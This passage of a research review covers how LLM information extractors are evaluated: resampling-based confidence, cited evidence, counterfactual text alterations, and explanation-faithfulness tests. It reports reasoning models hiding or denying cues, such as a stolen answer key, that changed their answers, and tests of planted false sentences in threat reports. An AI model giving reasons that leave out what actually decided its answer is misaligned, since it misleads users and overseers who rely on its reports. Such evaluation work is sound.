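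If the annotators shared the extractors' tendency to treat mentions as relevant, the true share of background mentions would be higher than 65.6%. But Qian, the preprint's only author, settled borderline cases against the extractors, which raises the estimate. Weighting also increased the share of background mentions from 37% of the sampled items to 66%, so some items counted for much more than others and the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Qian plans to have people check some of the labels.

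The mix of errors may differ in other fields. Threat reports refer to many older attacks, while invoices contain little comparable background. Medical notes often include a patient's history, so they may have the same problem as threat reports.

### Resampling against stated confidence

Stated confidence was nearly useless as a probability in the 2026 audit, since at least 97% of the scores were between 80 and 100. For vulnerabilities, agreement across five resampled runs was much better calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.21 across the training and test reports, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence.

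The low ECE also implies that the output varied widely between runs. Mean agreement cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, which here is at most 0.07 + 0.21 = 0.28, so on average a vulnerability appeared in fewer than two of the five runs. These runs used more randomness than those in the 2025 audit, so the figure does not apply to GPT-4o, but it shows how unstable individual extractions can be.

Qian also tested how well each score ranked the extractions. For each score, the table gives the precision of the top 30% of extractions minus the precision of all extractions, in percentage points. Mention count is the number of times the item appears in the report.

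| Model | Item | Stated confidence | Resampling agreement | Mention count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attacking group | 4 | 18 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attack methods | 7 | 15 | −3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Attacking group | 32 | 23 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Attack methods | 8 | 16 | −6 |

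Resampling agreement was the only score that helped by at least ten points in every row. Counting mentions worked better for the groups behind attacks, probably because a report names its main subject repeatedly. Counting failed for attack methods, which reports often describe without their standard names.

The gain of 12 or 13 points for vulnerabilities looks small but is close to the maximum. If a share a of all extractions is correct and a perfect ranking puts all of those in the top 30%, precision there is a/0.3, a gain of

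a/0.3 − a = 2.33a

Only about 5% to 6% of the vulnerabilities were correct, so keeping the top 30% could raise precision by at most 12 to 14 points. Resampling agreement therefore ranked them almost perfectly, yet more than four in five of the top 30% were still wrong. This limit also matters for the ten-point pass mark that Qian set in advance. On the training reports, agreement raised precision for vulnerabilities by only about six points, so it failed. But precision there was as low as 3%, and at that level even a perfect ranking would add only seven points.

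With so many wrong extractions, a reviewer mainly has to find the few correct ones, so it makes sense to start with the highest scores. In Qian's simulation, the top 20% of vulnerabilities by agreement contained 96% of the correct ones. For attacking groups, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong, so a rule that automatically accepted the most repeated names would have started with mostly false ones. The simulation did not measure how long real analysts would take or how many mistakes they would make.

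On 30 newer reports from 2022 to 2025, the scores still ranked the extractions usefully, but fixed cut-offs did not transfer, so analysts would need to set new ones for each collection.

### Extractions and their cited evidence

The models also had to cite evidence for each extraction, and Qian checked how often the two matched. At the strictest of three similarity thresholds, the match rate on the test reports was 24% for GLM-5.3-Flash, 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 40% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Qian concludes that explanations are currently the weak spot of extraction by language models.

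That goes too far, because the test can reject good evidence. In one case a model returned the standard name "Spearphishing Link" and cited a sentence about a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment. A reader could well accept the sentence as support, but it does not contain the name. Qian identifies this kind of mismatch as the main cause of the remaining failures.

Formatting also affected the match rate. In a trial on 30 reports, the rate was only 5% at first because line breaks in the PDF files had split sentences. Repairing them raised it to 22% without any change to the models' answers. With rates this low, a program could not reliably trace an extraction to its source by matching words. The rates do not measure how often the evidence failed to support the extraction, and even perfect matches would establish only groundedness.

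### One false sentence in the report

In the last part of the audit, Qian added one sentence to each of 45 reports, in the style of the original, and reran the two low-cost models.

| Added sentence | What the model did | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties a false vulnerability to the attack | Reported it as part of the attack | 95.6% | 100% |
| Blames the attack on another organization | Named that organization | 73.3% | 95.6% |
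| Mentions a false vulnerability but marks it as unrelated | Reported it as part of the attack | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Withdraws the true vulnerability | Dropped it | 34.1% | 76.2% |

The models were about as confident in the false items as in the true ones. Mean stated confidence in the false items was 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 86% for GLM-5.3-Flash, and resampling agreement was 0.89 for both. High agreement is to be expected, because each model reads the same false sentence in every run. Qian concludes that reviewers can use confidence to decide what to check first, but never to establish that something is true.

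Some of these results are arguably not extraction errors. A model asked to extract what a report claims should return the vulnerability that the report ties to the attack, even if the claim is false. By that standard, the first row shows correct extraction. A human reader with no other source would often give the same answer, unless the rest of the report contradicted the new sentence. Qian scored the answers against the original facts, so a model could pass only by ignoring part of its source.

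The sentence marked as unrelated is a much clearer test, because reporting the vulnerability contradicts the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 12 of 45 cases (95% interval roughly 15% to 42%), and GLM-5.3-Flash made it about twice. The models confused mention with relevance, as they did in most of the false positives, but the error rate was much lower than in the first row.

The retraction is the hardest case to score. GLM-5.3-Flash dropped the true vulnerability more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is worse if answers are scored against the original facts but better if the model should follow a correction. Since the rest of the report still describes the original attack, the most useful output would point out the contradiction. Meng and colleagues list contradictory sources among the three main causes of failure in this field, so the problem also arises without planted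 sentences.

Having a model check its own answers did not reliably filter out background mentions. When Qian asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether each extracted item was related to the attack, it approved 93.3% of the correct items and 92.5% of the false positives that appeared in the text. GLM-5.3-Flash distinguished between them better, approving 87.1% of the correct items and 50.1% of those false positives.

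Qian did not run the added-sentence test on GPT-6.1-Sol because of the cost. A stronger model might be better at ignoring a vulnerability that the text marks as unrelated. It could also detect an added claim that contradicts the rest of the report, but without a contradiction, it would need outside information to identify the claim as false.

Acting on a false claim harms a security team even if the model extracted the claim correctly. Comparing the report with a second one would often help, and Di Tizio and colleagues found more than one source for 75 of the 86 groups. But the comparison would have to flag disagreements for a person to resolve. Di Tizio and colleagues kept every vulnerability that any report named, and that rule would put the false one in the database next to the true one.

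## Altering the text to see whether the extraction follows it

A model can return a correct relation without using the sentence that states it. It may have memorized the fact in training, or guess it from the names, because a sentence that mentions a person and a city often gives a birthplace or a home. On an ordinary test set, reading, recalling and guessing can earn the same score. To tell them apart, researchers alter the text and check whether the answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise.

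### What each alteration can reveal

A model might have to label the relation in the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" as "born in", "visited" or "no relation". An evaluator can change either the relation or the names in the sentence and leave the other as it was.

| How the model gets its answer | Original | "Marie Curie visited Warsaw" | "Elena Sorin was born in Aarhus" |
|---|---|---|---|
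| Reads the stated relation | born in | visited | born in |
| Recalls a fact about the two names | born in | born in | nothing to recall: a guess or "no relation" |
| Guesses from seeing a person and a city | born in | born in | born in |

Changing the relation stated in the text exposes both recalling and guessing. Swapping the names exposes recalling but can miss guessing, because a model that answers "born in" for every person and city would pass. Real models probably mix reading, recalling and guessing, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence, and the studies below report rates.

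*Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) adds another check, which hides every word except the names. If the model still returns the same relation, the names alone were enough to produce it, but the model may still have used the rest of the sentence when it was visible.

### Swapping names in TACRED

TACRED makes it easy to rely on names. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, found only 420 different names among the subjects of TACRED's 15,509 test sentences, and one company, ShopperTrak, was the subject of 270. Given only the names, a fine-tuned classifier chose the correct label for more than 70% of the sentences. That figure may overstate how much the classifier relied on names, because about four fifths of TACRED's examples have the label "no relation". If the count includes those, a classifier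 that answered "no relation" whenever the context was hidden would also pass 70%.

The researchers then replaced the names of people and organizations with random ones of the same type from Wikipedia. Whenever the classifier still got a sentence right, they swapped the names again, up to 200 times. F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0 for a classifier called LUKE and from 74.6 to 49.3 for another called IRE. (They give LUKE's loss as 44%, but these scores make it 38%.)

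Replacing the names in a sentence about a loan agreement with "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter" changed LUKE's answer from "no relation" to "members". The new names suggest that relation, but the sentence does not state it.

The scores after swapping describe the worst names found in many attempts, so they say little about typical performance. If each new set of names has an independent chance p of causing an error, the share of sentences that survive 200 swaps is

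(1 − p)²⁰⁰

A classifier that fails on 1% of names would classify every swapped version correctly for only 13% of sentences. LUKE kept 62% of its F1, which would fit a failure rate of about 0.24% per swap if all sentences were equally vulnerable, but they surely are not, and LUKE probably failed on some at the first swap. F1 after a single swap would have shown how common the problem is.

A later test also suggests that the typical loss is smaller. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) ran RoBERTa on the ready-made set of altered sentences, and its F1 fell only from 71.1 to 62.3. This is probably because the names found by repeated swapping were ones that mislead a different classifier.

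### Keeping the names and changing the relation

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took pairs of names from Re-TACRED and inserted them into sentences that expressed a different relation between names of the same types. They kept only the pairs for which the model gave the original relation without seeing any sentence. Their memorization ratio is the number of answers that give the original relation, divided by the number that give either the original relation or the one in the new sentence.

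| Model | Prompt | New relation | Old relation | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 73.9% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Opinion and instruction | 79.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | The same, with altered examples | 80.0% | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain | 15.3% | 67.6% | 81.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Opinion and instruction, with altered examples | 77.3% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

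The opinion prompt presents the text as a statement by someone called Bob and asks for the relation "in Bob's opinion". The altered examples, up to 16 per prompt, are worked cases in which the text contradicts known facts. They account for nearly all of Llama's improvement, since adding them to the plain prompt lowered its ratio to 16.2%. Adding only the phrase "based on the given text" slightly raised GPT-3.5's ratio for relations, to 24.6%.

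These models date from 2022 and 2023. The ratio also doesn't separate recall from guessing. A model that misreads a sentence and falls back on the most common relation between a person and a city will sometimes give the old relation by chance. Putting unknown names into the same sentences would show how often this happens, and only the excess over that rate would come from memory of the particular names.

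In an example from Wang, Mo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to choose between "founder" and "visitor" for the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", and it chose "founder". It chose "visitor" after they replaced the names with placeholders and told it that the person could be Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and the company could be Google, Microsoft or Meta.

### Altered input for newer extractors

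In *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) made 14 kinds of alteration to entity, relation and event data. GPT-4 wrote most of the altered sentences, and people checked them. The prompted models received ten worked examples. KnowCoder-7B is a language model fine-tuned for extraction. These are F1 scores for named entity recognition:

| Alteration | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4-turbo | KnowCoder-7B |
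|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 60.6 | 87.4 |
| New names | 63.2 | 57.5 | 76.4 |
| Other words changed | 66.8 | 59.8 | 81.3 |
| Sentence extended | 65.9 | 58.2 | 79.6 |
| Spelling errors | 65.0 | 56.2 | 84.7 |
| All lowercase | 57.2 | 33.4 | 81.5 |

Replacing the names in the text lowered the score of the fine-tuned model, KnowCoder, by 11 points and the scores of the prompted models by three or four. The gap between these drops was larger for relations, where KnowCoder fell from 84.0 to 57.3 and DeepSeek-R1 from 37.4 to 33.1. Fine-tuning on one dataset probably teaches a model the names that recur in it. KnowCoder was still far ahead after the swap, so a smaller drop does not mean that a model extracts more accurately. A version of KnowCoder trained further on altered sentences scored 66.5 on relations with new names, compared with 60.6 for a version without that training.

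The lowercase results need more caution. On relations, GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 33.0 to 4.5. Capital letters help in spotting names, but strict scoring could also produce a drop of this size, because exact match can count "Jim Tressel" as an error when the text has "jim tressel".

New names can also make the task easier. *FLUKE* (2025) altered Wikipedia sentences in several ways and found that names from different regions produced the most revealing differences in entity recognition. Models usually recognized names from non-English-speaking regions more easily. A fair test should therefore draw its new names from many regions.

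Other tests change only the wording and keep the facts, so the output should stay the same. *Preserving Knowledge Invariance* (Qi et al., 2023) applied such a test to extraction without a fixed list of relations, and F1 fell by as much as 23.4 points. The models tested were mostly trained systems from the preceding decade.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure confidence or explanations, but the 2024 study of ChatGPT under input perturbations measured both on two entity datasets. Repeating that study with current models would show whether their confidence falls when unfamiliar names make them less accurate.

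### Texts that contradict well-known facts

The best recent evidence on conflicts between text and memory comes from question answering. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before a question about the same fact. Over 450 facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the text 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Llama 4 Maverick followed the text for only 72% of the best-known facts.

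This was an easy test, because the model could copy the answer from a single sentence. The models also did not know many of the facts. Without the false sentence, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62%. But both models also followed the text for 98.7% of the best-known facts, so missing knowledge does not explain the result.

The models followed the text less often if they had already answered from memory. When the false sentence came in the next turn of the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and to 72% and 71% for the best-known facts. An extraction system that first asks a model what it knows about a company and then supplies the document may therefore record more facts from the model's memory.

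Instructions had an even larger effect. On a sample of 100 facts, all five models followed the text essentially every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Extraction prompts usually ask for what the document states, which favours following the text.

Models may rely on memory again when the text is harder to interpret. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models often fell back on stored knowledge when they had to combine an altered premise with other facts. Extraction from a long document can require similar steps, for instance when one page renames a company and another reports its revenue.

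*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics with invented ones, making ten versions of each introduction. On questions whose changed answer was stated directly in the text, accuracy fell for all nine models tested, by 1.9 to 9.3 points. The drop was statistically significant for six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 7.3 to a gain of 0.8.

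Tighidet and colleagues reported that at most 1% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the real fact, but Claude gave only 41 wrong answers, too few to rule out a rate of several percent. A low rate is also to be expected, because a passage about an invented space programme contains little that would lead a model to the details of Apollo.

Memory can still raise the score on real passages by supplying the right answer when the model misreads the text. Suppose a model misreads 8% of passages but, when the passage is real, recalls the right answer in half of those cases. It would make errors on 4% of the real passages and 8% of the invented ones, and none of the extra errors would repeat a real fact. Over all question types, Claude's error rates were 4.3% on real passages and 7.7% on invented ones. These rates are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment does not show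 that it is the cause.

Accuracy fell as Tighidet and colleagues replaced up to half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A half-altered passage puts familiar names into false relations, so it tests how a model handles conflicts with its training data as well as unfamiliar content. Extracting from such a passage also resembles the common task of extracting new facts about a company covered in the training data.

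Accuracy on unaltered documents therefore cannot replace a test of whether answers follow the evidence. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) measures the two separately to compare how training changes each, and extraction benchmarks could also report them separately.

### When the requested fact is absent

Another test is to delete the fact. If a document no longer gives a company's headquarters, the right output is an empty field. A model that fills in the correct city has recalled or guessed it.

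Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the text states only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. When asked whether Gates founded Microsoft, GPT-3.5 answered yes, which is true but has no support in the text. The researchers then tested 113 multiple-choice questions about the news, with "I don't know" as one of the choices. The documents did not contain the answers to 50 of the questions.

| Model | Prompt | Right when the answer was absent | Right when it was present |
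|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 30.6% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Opinion and instruction | 87.8% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain | 14.3% | 88.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Opinion and instruction, with examples | 91.8% | 43.5% |

The better prompt made GPT-3.5 more selective, but Llama-2 mostly just declined more often, including on more than half of the questions it could have answered or should at least have attempted. A model's score on questions whose answers are absent from the text is therefore hard to interpret without its score on questions whose answers are present.

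Missing facts are hardest to handle when the text contains something similar. *Thomson* (2026) describes FaithEval, a benchmark with 2,400 questions whose passages are relevant but lack a detail needed for the answer. One passage gives 2009 figures for people who drive to work alone but only 2015 figures for those who share a car. The question asks which group was larger in 2009, so the right answer is "unknown". In extraction, a model could likewise use a figure from the wrong year, for example by entering this year's revenue in a field for last year's.

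Tighidet and colleagues also asked models for information missing from their passages. If memory were the main reason models fill such gaps, they should do clearly better on invented passages, where they have nothing to recall. On the simplest questions, six of the nine models did slightly better on invented passages and three did slightly worse, which is at most weak evidence of this effect.

Benchmarks for structured records differ in how they score blanks. Ferguson and colleagues count a missing value and an invented one as different errors, because one loses true information and the other adds false information. *BatteryLake* (2026), which extracts descriptions of battery datasets, also counts correct blanks separately and requires a quoted passage supporting each value. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a correct blank raises both precision and recall, while an invented value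 lowers both. An empty output would therefore score an F1 of 60% on a form with ten single-value fields, six of them blank in the reference. Scoring filled and blank fields separately would prevent this.

Resampling may not catch invented values. Kumar argues that a prompt that demands a value for every field can make the model invent one on every run, so agreement between runs would be high. A direct test would be to delete a fact from the document, rerun the extraction, and measure how often the value remains and whether the model's confidence in it drops.

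### Objections and controls

Some altered sentences are so odd that a careful reader would reject them, so a model that ignores them may be responding sensibly. Jeripity Venkata's random replacements made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. They also made John Farrow, a film director who died decades before *Breaking Bad* began in 2008, the director of that series.

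Jeripity Venkata thinks the kind of passage used explains a contradiction between two older studies. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages in 2021, and models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluently written passages in 2024, and models followed the text about 96% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not test both kinds of passage on the same model.

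A good control is a question whose answer should stay the same after the alteration. Tighidet and colleagues included such questions. Accuracy fell by 0 to 3.3 points on those with directly stated answers, compared with 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions whose answers changed. If awkward text were the only cause, accuracy should have fallen about equally on both kinds. The researchers also wrote rules that kept dates in order, totals correct and ages believable.

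Altering a sentence can also change its correct label without anyone noticing. One original sentence used by Zhu and colleagues mentions "Ohio State Coach Jim Tressel" and is labelled as showing that Tressel lives in Ohio. The altered version has "Michigan State Coach John Smith" and keeps the label. Someone who knows of Tressel might accept the original label, but the new sentence does not establish where John Smith lives. A model that read it carefully and returned nothing would lose credit. This may have inflated KnowCoder's loss of 33.5 points on the NYT dataset, whose labels come from matching news sentences to a knowledge base. KnowCoder lost 9.9 points on ACE05, which people annotated.

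Faulty annotations cause similar trouble. Wang, Hooi and colleagues found that more than 10% of TACRED's test sentences had errors in the marked names or their types, including one that marked "his" as an organization. They removed those sentences before swapping. The best control is to have people label the altered text without seeing the original or its label. Human checking matters even when a strong model writes the draft. Tighidet and colleagues' 15 annotators had to step in on almost half of the question-and-answer pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 drafted.

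The last objection is that a model sometimes has to know something about the names to understand the text. To choose between "born in city" and "born in country", it has to know that Warsaw is a city. When Wang, Mo and colleagues replaced all names with undefined placeholders, GPT-3.5's memorization ratio fell to zero, but its F1 also fell, from 71.8 to 37.9. Hiding the names from LUKE cut its F1 on TACRED from 72.7 to 21.3, and giving it the names' types raised the score to 44.9. Adding the types helped IRE more, raising its F1 from 22.0 to 60.9.

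Evaluators can supply this knowledge by including entity types in both versions of the text. With the types included, RoBERTa lost 5.7 points on the altered TACRED sentences instead of 8.8, so missing type information may explain about a third of the original drop. Zhou and colleagues used another control, putting well-known names into a new relation. The model can still use what it learned about each name, but the relation it learned between them no longer matches the text.

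## Testing whether explanations reflect how the answer was reached

Reader ratings measure an explanation's plausibility, and checks against the source measure its groundedness. The expert ratings of ChatGPT's reasons therefore did not test faithfulness. To test it, an evaluator must change something that may have influenced the answer, rerun the model, and compare the result with the explanation.

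### Adding a cue that sways the answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023 for chain-of-thought explanations, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe how it works:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Add a cue that points to another answer, such as a user's suggestion, or worked examples in which the right choice is always (A).
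3. Find the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues found that such cues changed the answers but the explanations left them out. If a cue caused the change, an explanation that gives only other reasons omits something that decided the answer.

In extraction, the cue could be a draft label from an earlier annotator. Suppose a model reads "Tarnwick Lines sued Elena Sorin in Aarhus" and answers "no relation", but switches to "works for" when the prompt includes a draft label of "works for". If the model then explains that companies often sue their own staff, its explanation omits the label that changed its answer. If it mentions the label, it has disclosed the influence that the evaluator planted, but there may be others. If the answer doesn't change, the test can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

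Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the cue and so shouldn't be expected to mention it. Even if they are right, the explanation is still inaccurate and misleads users who rely on the stated reason.

### Removing the words that the explanation cites

If an answer depends on certain words, it should change when they are gone. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, turned this into a test that works even without access to a model's probabilities:

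1. The model classifies a text and may answer "unknown".
2. It lists the words without which it could not have decided.
3. A program replaces those words with the marker "REDACTED".
4. The model classifies the redacted text in a new conversation, so that its earlier reply cannot influence it.
5. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

Madsen and colleagues tested five open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and pairs of texts where the model had to judge whether one follows from the other. The results depended heavily on the task. Llama 2 70B's word lists passed the test on the text pairs and the simpler questions, but not on the reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference to Llama 2's results.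 The researchers conclude that users should not trust such explanations in general.

The test included only texts that the model had classified correctly, much as the ChatGPT studies discarded the reasons for wrong extractions, so it doesn't show whether explanations of errors are more or less faithful than explanations of correct answers. A model could also pass by listing nearly every word. The researchers did not see this happen, but redacting the same number of other words would be a good control.

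Here is how the test could work on the sentence "In March the ferry operator Tarnwick Lines hired Elena Sorin as chief engineer in Aarhus", if the model answers "works for" and cites the word "hired":

| Words replaced | If the answer stays "works for" | If the answer becomes "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| hired | The model did not need this word | The answer depended on this word, or the model reacted to the gap |
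| In March (control) | A gap alone does not change the answer | The model reacts to gaps, so the first test is unreliable |
| as chief engineer | The model did not need the job title | The job title mattered, but the explanation left it out |
| hired, as chief engineer | The model probably guessed from seeing a person and a company | At least one of the two phrases mattered, if the control passed |

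If the answer in the first row stays the same without "hired", the explanation may still be partly right, because the model could have used both the verb and the job title when either was enough. Only the test in the last row can distinguish this from a guess.

The model's answer could change to "unknown" even if the model had not reasoned from hiring to employment. It might return "works for" whenever "hired" appears between the names of a company and a person. An evaluator could easily check this by testing whether the model gives the same answer for "Tarnwick Lines never hired Elena Sorin".

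With token probabilities, the test can give a degree instead of a pass or fail. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the evidence for their answers, uses two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | whole text) − p(answer | text without the cited words)

sufficiency = p(answer | whole text) − p(answer | cited words only)

Comprehensiveness should be high, and sufficiency should be near zero because the cited words alone should produce nearly the same answer. Suppose "works for" has a probability of 0.97 given the whole sentence, 0.90 without "hired", and 0.25 without both "hired" and "as chief engineer". Comprehensiveness is only 0.07 for "hired" but 0.72 for the two phrases together, so an explanation that cites only "hired" is seriously incomplete.

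### Editing the text until the answer changes

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained a program to insert a few words into a text so that the model's answer changed. They then checked whether the model's new explanation contained any of the inserted words.

In one example, a model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the statement "A tall person in a suit". It called the statement neutral, meaning that the description neither supports nor contradicts it. The program then inserted "blue" before "suit", which changed the model's answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the color.

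The models were versions of T5, a small language model, fine-tuned to give both labels and explanations. The ranges below cover four ways of training them.

| Dataset | Task | Texts where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, inserted words missing from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 50% to 60% | 41% to 53% |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 50% to 54% | 75% to 86% |
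| ComVE | Which of two sentences defies common sense? | 47% to 51% | 67% to 80% |

The program tried four insertions at each of four positions, so these rates measure how often a search for failures succeeded. Atanasova and colleagues stress that they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary explanation is unfaithful. An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. The researchers think this is rare but did not measure it.

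The check for inserted words is also lenient, because an explanation can repeat a word without giving it as the reason. Inserting "nearly" before "hired" in the Tarnwick sentence should change the relation to "no relation". A faithful explanation would state that the hiring didn't happen. But an explanation that quotes "nearly hired" and attributes the answer to the missing job contract would still pass the check.

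Madsen and colleagues also had the model write the edit itself. It had to change the text so that it would give a different answer, and they checked in a new conversation whether it did. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same check to study whether training can improve such explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models succeeded much more often (the correlation between size and success was 0.87), and their edits agreed better with the evidence people had marked.

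The study treats this as a gain in faithfulness, but better language skills could produce the same result. A strong model can predict that changing "hired" to "sued" should change the relation, and it will probably label the new sentence correctly. It would pass even if its original answer had depended on the job title. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that a model could pass without any insight into its own workings if it imitates people well enough when both editing and classifying.

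### The written reasoning of newer models

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, which might make their explanations more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention cues significantly more often than other models do. But when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

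*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the 25% and 39% figures and describes a similar test of 12 open models on 498 questions about academic subjects. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning in each of these runs acknowledged the cue, and compared the results with those of a second method, which searched for typical phrases and referred unclear cases to three other models.

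| Cue | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
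| The answer comes from a key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Individual models scored from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) when Claude was the judge, with no clear relation to size. For some models, the score depended heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with Claude and 98.9% with the second method.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the cues in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a possible change in the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cues were used and how acknowledgment was judged.

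Young ran each question only once without a cue, so some answers may have changed by chance. A sixth cue only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers then changed to it, which gives a rough estimate of the number of chance changes. If 186 of the changes in the table's first row were also due to chance, they would make up 29% of that row, and the acknowledgment rate among the remaining cases could be as high as 50%. In the row for the stolen key, they would make up only 6%. Repeating the questions without a cue would show how often answers change by chance.

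A rough keyword search found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the working notes but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it, so it is unsurprising that short answers left out the cue, though Young interprets the difference as systematic suppression. In extraction, a program that saves only the finished record would still lose most mentions of the cue.

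Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same is true of extraction, explanations may be least informative about influences that usually help. For example, a familiar company name often leads to the right relation, but a model may rarely mention it as a reason.

### Supporting quotes

Many extraction systems prompt the model to quote the passage each value came from. The quote serves as an explanation, and an evaluator can test whether it is in the text, whether it supports the value, and whether the model used it to produce the value.

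A program can check the first point, but it has to allow for harmless differences. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, a study of labels for genomics data, searched for each quote twice. The first search ignored only capital letters and spacing, while the second also ignored punctuation and other symbols. The difference between the two match rates shows how many mismatches were cosmetic. *Interaction-finder*, which extracts links between biological entities from papers, accepts any quote with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the source. "Tarnwick Lines did hire Elena Sorin" and "Tarnwick Lines did not hire Elena Sorin" have a similarity of 70/74 = 0.95 by the character measure used earlier for soft matching, so a threshold of 0.8 can accept a quote that reverses the source's meaning.

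Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, ran the largest of these checks. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 extracted about 5.5 million traits of plants and animals, such as size and preferred temperature, and quoted a phrase for nearly all of them. A filter rejected about 15% of the model's proposed values because it could not find their quotes. A later search found 90.1% of the stored values' quotes word for word. Many of the rest came from data fields the search did not cover.

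Wang then read 100 of the quotes and judged that all of them supported their values (95% interval: 96.3% to 100%). This is encouraging, but Wang was the only rater and had built the system. The quotes also came from descriptions written by another language model, so a quote could match its description and support its value even if the description was wrong. Wang does not claim that the individual values are correct.

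Support was much weaker in medical question answering. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions from clinical guidelines and asked them to support every claim with exact quotes. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In one answer, Claude recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote included only the aspirin, not the week.

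Most of the missing evidence was in the passages the models had read. Searching those passages raised the share of supported claims to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5, so the main fault was incomplete quoting. A language model judged whether claims were supported, but it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims. An extracted field usually contains a smaller claim than a sentence of medical advice, so its quote needs to support less. An event record with a date, a place and four participants is more like the medical sentence, and a separate quote for each participant would be safer than one for the whole event.

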